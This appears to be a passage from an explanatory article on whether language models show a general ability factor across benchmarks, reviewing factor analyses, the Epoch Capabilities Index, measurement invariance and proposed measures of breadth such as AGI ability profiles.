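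Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models' capabilities are not monolithic, but the three factors were positively correlated. The correlation was 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling, though the last could be due to chance. Correlated factors, like Thurstone's separate human abilities, do not rule out a general factor that influences all of them. The sample of models was very small for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the correlations poorly, although a second statistical method grouped the tasks similarly.

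Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing their names. They compared the remaining 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. The average correlation between people's test scores is about 0.45 to 0.50.

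The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites this result as 85 percent, but the journal article and the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) both give 65.6.

Part of the difference between models and people probably comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores more consistent. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar, with nine of the twelve coming from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically a single test. None of the twelve covered spatial ability. Ilić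 and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. Their original prediction of a general factor above four narrower ones also failed, and they arrived at the final structure only after exploring the data.

### Epoch AI's analysis

Epoch AI publishes correlations between 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair has at least five models in common. These are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation is 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage on the page swaps the last two figures, but only this order fits Epoch's conclusion that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them.) A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

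Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a 2025 principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

The second component was much weaker, about as large as one might find in random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but comparatively poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks, so the component may reflect one company's priorities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos later found four Claude models among the top five on their second component. But that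 component contrasted coding and long documents with web search and competition mathematics, so the two analyses agree more on which models score high than on which skills set them apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, and early models have often been tested on different benchmarks from recent ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, solves this by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Examiners use the same approach to compare pupils who took different exams.

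In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)*

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability (its index value), *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low to receive an index value.

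WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so scores rise faster with capability on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Later that month Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. By the formula, models at 169 and 174 should both score over 99 percent on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish them. On WeirdML they should score about 87 and 91 percent.

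The index gives every model a single number, which assumes that one dimension is enough. Epoch AI defends this by noting that models' actual scores are close to those the index predicts. The median correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, and Epoch AI acknowledges that high correlations are expected because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's value by training for particular benchmarks. It publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general index of 160.

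### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined whether the correlations have changed over time. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Only 19 models had scores on all five, and among these the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

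Krakauer then left out the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

| Period of release | Models | Variance taken by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer connects the fall to 64 percent with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But that figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, and usually well over a third by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual significance test is impossible with so few models and calls the result descriptive. The four benchmarks were also old,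 and leading models scored close to the maximum on them, which can weaken correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

The five-benchmark analysis gives somewhat better evidence of a decline. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models from the second period and 77 percent among seven from the third. Both figures are higher than chance would explain, but the difference between them could still be due to chance. A separate test for a change over time was significant, but Krakauer cautions that it used overlapping sets of models and that its result could reflect general progress rather than a change in structure.

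The paper reports some of its correlations inconsistently. It claims 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks form 28, and the paper gives correlations from 0.42 to 0.96 for a set of eight, with a mean of 0.82. Its chart of the six benchmarks includes a correlation of only 0.04 between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro isn't one of the eight, so both figures can be right, but the minimum of 0.42 then applies only to the older set of eight. The paper also uses the mean of 0.82 for its five-benchmark analysis, where a first component that explains 90 percent of the variance with nearly equal weights implies a mean of about 0.87.

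Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the mean was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but most of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. The first component is nearly an equal-weighted average of the scores, so each model's remainders add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. Five remainders that sum to zero and have equal spread must have a mean correlation of −0.25, even if there are no trade-offs between skills.

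### Larger samples from 2026

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed how more than 4,000 downloadable open models answered individual questions from six benchmarks, and compared six possible factor structures. They preferred one with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, this structure assigned the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 95 percent of the time. A general factor alone did so about 90 percent of the time. Six unrelated factors also reached 95 percent, but fit the correlations among the questions less well.

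The general factor rose strongly with model size, but training had more specific effects. After accounting for the general factor, models trained to follow instructions did better on an instruction-following test but worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Many models in the sample were variants or mergers of a few originals, so 4,000 models provide less evidence than 4,000 unrelated people would. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model, among other things, and ranked the models again by the general factor. The new ranking correlated 0.86 with the original, and about 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent. The general factor evidently separates strong models from weak ones better than it ranks the strongest.

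*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. If the factor explains all the correlations, any two of the benchmarks should correlate at more than about 0.58 (0.76 × 0.76).

Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered the widest range of tests, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3 percent of the possible scores were available. Within this data, they analyzed tables with no missing scores, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on thirteen. The first component explained between 78 and 90 percent of the variance, and the first two together explained more than 90 percent in every table. When they used only reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively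 with the first component.

An informal analysis from 2026 sorted 27 benchmarks into four groups, based on how much models' relative standing differed from one benchmark to another. The first group combined office work, programming and chess puzzles. The second combined hard science and mathematics questions with a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. The third contained tests of factual accuracy and writing, and the fourth was a mixture of difficult recent benchmarks. The author offered this as a rough first attempt and did not expect the groups to last, because many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common and different grouping methods gave different results. Such methods can also divide benchmarks into groups when a single dimension explains most of the scores, so the four groups are not evidence against a general factor.

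### Why the shares differ

These are the main results. The last column mixes factors and components, so its percentages are not directly comparable.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (largest of three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% (first component) |
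| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (single factor) |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% (first component) |

The choice of method alone can change the figure considerably. If *K* tests all correlate equally at *r*, the first component takes this share of the variance:

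*share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K*

When the correlations vary, putting their average into the formula gives the first component's minimum share of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, whose correlations average 0.73, that minimum is about 75 percent, although the general factor accounts for only 66 percent. Adding tests lowers the first component's share even if the correlations stay the same. With correlations of 0.5, the share is 62.5 percent for four tests and about 51 percent for forty.

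The range of models tested matters at least as much. Suppose five tests correlate at 0.5 within a group of similar models, because half the variance in each test comes from general ability and half is specific to that test. If researchers add much weaker and much stronger models, the standard deviation of general ability may double, which quadruples its variance, while the test-specific variance stays the same. The correlation then rises to (4 × 0.5) ÷ (4 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8. The first principal component's share of the variance rises from 60 to 84 percent, even though the tests and the original models are unchanged.

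Differences in release date account for some of the correlation between benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Krakauer estimated how much scores rose with release date and removed that trend from his five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, so progress over time explained some of the correlation but not most of it.

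Including similar benchmarks, such as the three nearly identical knowledge tests in Ilić and Gignac's study, also raises the share of variance that the first component explains. Including more varied tasks, such as video, computer use and games, can lower it. This may be one reason why the first component explains less of the variance in Epoch AI's analysis than in most of the others.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle missing scores. Krakauer's main analysis leaves out 20 of the 39 models. Epoch AI filled gaps with estimates based on the five most similar cases, which can make the data look more regular than they are. The first attempt at the informal grouping replaced every missing score with the average value. This grouped the benchmarks largely by release date, because those released together were missing scores for the same models.

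Correlations between benchmark scores weaken when tests are saturated, with most models scoring close to the maximum. The small differences that remain may come mostly from luck or faulty questions. Suppose only a quarter of the variance on each of two saturated tests reflects real differences between models. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.8 × √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.2. Tests that are much too hard have the same problem, since nearly every model scores close to zero.

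### Predicting one benchmark from others

Despite these differences, the studies all show that a model's scores on some benchmarks help predict its scores on others. This holds whether the common dimension is one underlying ability (which Epoch AI calls the "deep" possibility) or many abilities that developers improve at the same time (the "contingent" possibility).

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested such predictions by hiding half of each model's known scores and estimating them from the other half and from other models' results. Their method starts from the model's average and the benchmark's average, then corrects the estimate using two further dimensions. The median error was 4.6 points, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. It fell to 3.9 points when they predicted from the best five benchmarks, which were Humanity's Last Exam and tests of advanced science, competitive programming, general knowledge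 and abstract puzzles.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a stricter test that more closely resembled assessing a new model. They predicted benchmark scores for each of 27 models using only data from before its release and five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points. A customer who wants to know whether a model will score nearer 40 or 80 percent on a benchmark could therefore often skip running it. But an error of five points can reverse the order of two closely matched models, and about half of the errors were at least that large.

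The predictions were also limited to benchmarks that developers and testers commonly report. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 316 benchmarks, merged variants of the same test and dropped those with scores for fewer than eight models, which left 133. Their method learns how a benchmark relates to the others from the scores of models already tested on it, so it cannot predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on.

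## What a general factor among models does and does not show

A language model's scores on some common benchmarks predict its scores on others fairly well. In people, such correlations also support predictions about untested tasks. Whether they do so for models depends on what causes the correlations, because a strong general factor can appear even when no skill helps any other.

### Ten unrelated skills

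Suppose a company has ten teams, and each improves one skill of the company's models, such as translation, programming or reading charts. The skills are unrelated, so work on one never helps another, but every team makes progress every year. The level of model *j* at skill *i* is then

*x<sub>ij</sub> = T<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>ij</sub>*

where *T<sub>j</sub>* is a trend that rises with the release date and is the same for all ten skills, and *u<sub>ij</sub>* is the model's own deviation from the trend at that skill. If the trend has a variance of 4 across the company's models and each skill's own part has a variance of 1, any two skills correlate at 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The first component takes (1 + 9 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 82 percent of the variance. Many studies of real models report a first component of about this strength, yet here a breakthrough in translation would leave the other nine skills unchanged.

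Age has the same effect on human data. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Psychologists therefore compare people of the same age, as Spearman did when he adjusted his schoolboys' marks for age, and test scores still correlate after the adjustment. In the ten-skill company, comparing only models released at the same time removes the trend, and the correlations fall to zero.

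In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer made this adjustment for real models by correlating their distances from the release-date trend instead of their scores. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90 with an average of 0.71. Real models released at the same time therefore differ in overall strength.

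That still doesn't show that the skills help one another, because developers differ in resources as well as timing. A small company's model will be worse at most tasks than a model that a leading laboratory releases the same week using a hundred times the computing power. If *T* depends on the budget as well as the date, all ten skills will correlate among models released on the same date even if none of the skills helps another.

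Krakauer considers the positive correlations within short periods to be the strongest evidence that the factor is more than a by-product of general progress. But one of the two periods lasted thirteen months, and by Krakauer's own estimate, scores on the competition mathematics benchmark were rising by 34 points a year.

### Variants of the same model

A general factor can also arise because many models are closely related. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, lists about 4,500 models, many of which are variants of a few originals. If every model were a close variant of one of two originals, almost any two tests would correlate at nearly 1 if the same original did better on both, and at nearly −1 if not. A strong general factor would then appear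 if one original were better on most tests, for whatever reason.

A less extreme case is 4,000 models in 40 families of 100, with 90 percent of the variance in scores between families. By Kish's formula, these models provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones. Variants do not always raise correlations, but they make the correlations much less certain than they would be if all the models were independent.

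*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns at the University of Oxford, adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If a company holds back every model that got worse at something, skills will correlate more strongly among the models it releases than among all the models it trains.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

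Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, so Kearns examined how much of the general factor comes from size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm, reading facts from a table and keeping track of objects as they change places. The models ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters.

The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each task's scores from model size, subtracted the predictions from the scores, and correlated what remained. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

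The structured capabilities model builds size into the factor analysis itself:

*ability<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> log(n) + remainder*

*score<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub>L<sub>ik</sub> ability<sub>k</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w<sub>k</sub>* is how strongly ability *k* depends on size, *L<sub>ik</sub>* is how much task *i* draws on that ability, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is error specific to the task. Kearns first converts the scores to a scale that allows for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off at the top and bottom, then uses a statistical program to find five abilities that best fit them.

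An ordinary factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor. In the structured model this factor disappears, and Kearns concludes that it was a stand-in for size. But the thesis also reports an analysis that converted the scores and left size out, with almost the same result:

| Analysis | Largest factor's share of the common variance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72% | 16% | – |
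| Converted scores, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Converted scores, with size (the structured model) | 41% | 36% | 14% |

So the change of scale broke up the dominant factor, and adding model size made hardly any difference. A more even split doesn't rule out a general factor either. The method allows the abilities to correlate, and they probably do, since the three main ones all increase with model size. The ability behind simple counting and parsing appears first, while the one needed to follow a changing situation over several steps appears mainly in the largest models. The analysis may therefore have sorted the tasks partly by difficulty.

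Kearns tested predictions by leaving out one task at a time. The program estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 tasks. It used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to learn how those abilities related to the missing task, then predicted the top 20 percent's scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.156 on the converted scale, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone.

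The advantage over principal components could easily be due to chance, and about 70 percent of it comes from a single task. The advantage over size is more convincing, because both methods beat size alone on all 19 tasks. A model's other scores evidently contain information that its size does not, so the general factor is unlikely to be just a measure of size. It could still reflect other things that money buys, such as more or better training data.

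### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. The ten-skill company is an example of the contingent world.

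AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI sees its "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make the Claude models of the time exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This is stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy such material if general training were enough. However, material for one industry might also help in others.

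A more direct test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. Scores on it should follow the general factor closely in the deep world but hardly at all in the contingent world, where the skill would be like an eleventh one to which the company had assigned no team. Scores from twenty varied models would usually be enough to tell a correlation of 0.9 from one of zero.

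Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

Researchers could also train a model on one skill and see which others improve. Sühr and colleagues see such experiments as an advantage over psychology, because researchers can alter a model or its training data and observe the effect directly. If many other skills improved, that would be good evidence for the deep world. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because human abilities correlate even though practice at one task does not reliably improve people's other skills.

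### Measurement invariance

Even if one ability does lie behind models' scores, it need not be the ability that the same tests measure in people. Sühr and colleagues write the relation between a score and an underlying trait as

*X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>*

where *ξ* is the trait, *α<sub>i</sub>* is the expected score on item *i* when *ξ* is zero, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how much the score rises with the trait, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is noise. Measurement invariance is the condition that this relation is the same in two populations, so that equal scores mean the same thing.

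Suppose that on a chemistry exam *α* is 50 and *λ* is 10 for people, while *α* is 70 and *λ* is 5 for models. A score of 80 then indicates an ability of 3 in a person but only 2 in a model. Using the human values for the model would overestimate its ability.

Invariance can fail because two groups reach their answers in different ways. The blogger Cremieux imagines giving a test to two groups after showing one of them the answer key. The test would measure intelligence in one group and memory in the other, so the same score would predict different things. Something similar happened when researchers gave students a medical admissions exam twice. Scores from the first sitting correlated with intelligence and predicted grades over three years, while scores from the second correlated much more with memory and did not predict grades.

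Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop tests for AI instead. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular group of people, and its scores have no established meaning outside that group. They compare giving a model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

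For example, a questionnaire item about being inventive is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 among 470 people but 0.25 in 100 sets of answers from GPT-4. The trait therefore accounted for 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 470 people differed from one another, whereas the 100 sets of answers came from one model and differed largely by chance. A model with a perfectly stable character would give the same answers every time, so no one could calculate its loadings. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answers did not vary, and they acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

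Other studies of personality and attitudes suggest that tests designed for humans work poorly on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and in some cases correlated negatively with it. But none of these tests measures mental ability, and there is less evidence about how well human tests of mental ability work on models.

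Cremieux tried to check invariance on an ability test by giving Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, the same 26 pattern puzzles fifty times. The answers varied too little for the analysis to work. But the puzzles people found difficult were not the ones Claude tended to get wrong, which suggests that people and Claude solved them differently.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) points to a similar mismatch across whole benchmarks. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

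Comparisons among models don't require invariance with people. A law firm could learn from other models' records how bar examination scores relate to legal work, whatever the examination measures in people. But the relation would have to be similar from one model to the next, and Sühr and colleagues also doubt that it is. MMLU, for example, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law would raise a model's average considerably. They consider it absurd to say that such training would raise the model's general intelligence.

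### Human categories of ability

Psychologists group tests by the abilities they measure, such as verbal or mathematical ability. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether benchmarks form similar groups. The researchers collected results for more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks, labelled each benchmark with a human ability and grouped the benchmarks by how similarly they ranked the models. The main analysis covered 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so that differences in size would not determine the rankings.

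Some groups matched the human labels. The six collections of exam questions fell into one group, and two mathematics benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.86. But three summarisation benchmarks fell into three different groups, and one test of common sense had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with two others. Among 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, the knowledge benchmarks formed one group, while the comprehension benchmarks were spread across several.

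Zan and colleagues advise users to test a model on each new need instead of guessing how it will perform from which abilities go together in people. The advice is sensible, but the mismatches may partly come from the benchmarks. Two of the three summarising tests are in Chinese and the third is in English, so they may separate models by how well they handle each language. The study also has no human scores on these benchmarks, so the claim that people's scores would group as labelled is an assumption. Its models are much smaller and older than today's leading ones, so the particular groups it found may no longer hold.

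### Achievement or the ability to solve new problems

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills) from fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Ilić and Gignac concluded that the general factor among models resembles crystallised intelligence, so they preferred to speak of achievement. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence. This result was likely because they relied on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge.

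*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise interprets the strong general factor it finds partly as a sign that popular benchmarks overlap. It recommends adding tests of more basic mental tasks.

The four-axis index measures the two kinds of intelligence separately, with abstract puzzles on one axis and scientific questions on another. In late August 2026, the leading models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On the puzzle axis, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

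These estimates are uncertain because the index had scores for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Four of its ten runs put the leading models below the average person on the puzzle axis, and developers have released stronger models since. But the four axes predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, at least when the data included people as well as models.

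Accumulated knowledge can't fully explain what current models do, because some have settled famous open problems with proofs that nobody had found before. But a model could become inventive in mathematics through practice and still be much less inventive in fields where it has practised little. If the general factor mainly reflects what developers have trained models to do, it will predict performance better on similar work than on work that nobody has trained them for.

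### Whether AI has an IQ

Some critics conclude that there is no IQ for AI. They point out that nobody agrees on a test for it and that AI has gained abilities in an order nobody expected. Computers beat chess champions long before they could hold a conversation, and later chatbots wrote fluent essays but miscounted the letters in a word. Each new generation of models also surprised its own developers. The critics argue that if there were a general factor, researchers could test a few skills and predict the others.

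Defenders reply that this standard is too strict. A general factor means only that models which are better at some tasks tend to be better at others. It need not predict every ability or the order in which abilities appear. Many skills improved together from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and a general factor consists of such correlated gains. Some add that we should expect to find one, since larger models with more training data get better at so many things.

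The equation for measurement invariance shows why both sides can be right. Correlations between tests depend on the *λ* values, and a general factor will appear if these are all positive. The order in which models become good at tasks depends largely on the *α* values, which set how easy each task is for them. Models can therefore have a strong general factor and still do better at doctoral chemistry than at a puzzle that most adults solve immediately. The factor supports the claim that one model is stronger overall than another, but it gives no reason to expect a model that is expert at chemistry to have a human expert's other abilities.

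Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted missing scores from other scores to within about five points, so the critics are wrong if they mean that some scores don't help predict others. Such predictions can work even in the contingent world. In the ten-skill company, skill levels have a standard deviation of 2.24, but a model's levels at nine skills predict its tenth with a typical error of only 1.05, although none of the ten affects any other. Psychologists also make useful predictions from test scores without agreeing on why human abilities correlate.

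The predictions hold only while all ten teams keep working. Epoch AI expects that in a contingent world, models would keep improving quite generally, but only while developers were able and willing to pay for each improvement. If the company closed the chart-reading team, the other nine skills would keep improving, and anyone who used them to estimate chart reading would overestimate it by more each year.

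## Ways of measuring breadth

Correlations among benchmarks can't reveal a weakness at tasks that no benchmark covers, so researchers have proposed ways to measure a model's breadth directly. The proposals differ in how testers choose the tasks and in whether they give a model one overall score or a separate score for each kind of task. These choices determine whether a model that is competent only at certain clusters of tasks could still look general.

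### Lists of human abilities

Testers can list human mental abilities and test a model on all of them, including those developers seldom advertise. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists built from over a century of correlations between people's test scores. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

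The list has ten abilities, worth 10 points each, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide into smaller parts. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A grader gives the model tasks for every part, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and judges whether it has the ability. The result is a total out of 100 and a profile of ten scores:

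| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

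Both models are far behind today's, but the table shows that a total can hide large gaps between abilities. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90 percent would be badly impaired if it could store nothing, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total. The total also depends on how they divide the list of abilities. If the two long-term memory abilities counted as one, GPT-5 would score 61 percent. Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so a model that proves famous conjectures gets no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did.

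Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another, and they don't allow it. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time it answers, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that, under this rule, a generally intelligent system need not score 100 percent. If graders forbid outside tools on the memory tests, it argues, GPT-5's zero is no surprise. The objection is fair if the question is whether a system can do a job, because reliable notes may work as well as built-in memory. But a separate memory score still helps predict which jobs the system will fail at. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

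An ordinary average lets high scores make up for a zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages:

*AGI<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n]<sup>1/p</sup>*

Here *s<sub>1</sub>* to *s<sub>n</sub>* are the scores for the separate abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, the lowest scores count for more. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores' product. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent, the total that Hendrycks and colleagues first gave it, to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 percent to 7 percent.

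The stricter figures depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores in the table is about 15 percent if that number is one millionth, and about 39 percent if it is 1 percent. No test could distinguish a memory score of one millionth from a score of zero, so the stricter total is as arbitrary as the ordinary one, while the profile of scores requires no such choice.

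Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine the basic faculties. The researchers want private tasks in varied formats, with an independent party to check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

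Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method only with imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. They report large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build the missing tests. Until those tests exist, a profile will be most reliable for the faculties that existing benchmarks cover, such as problem solving and knowledge.

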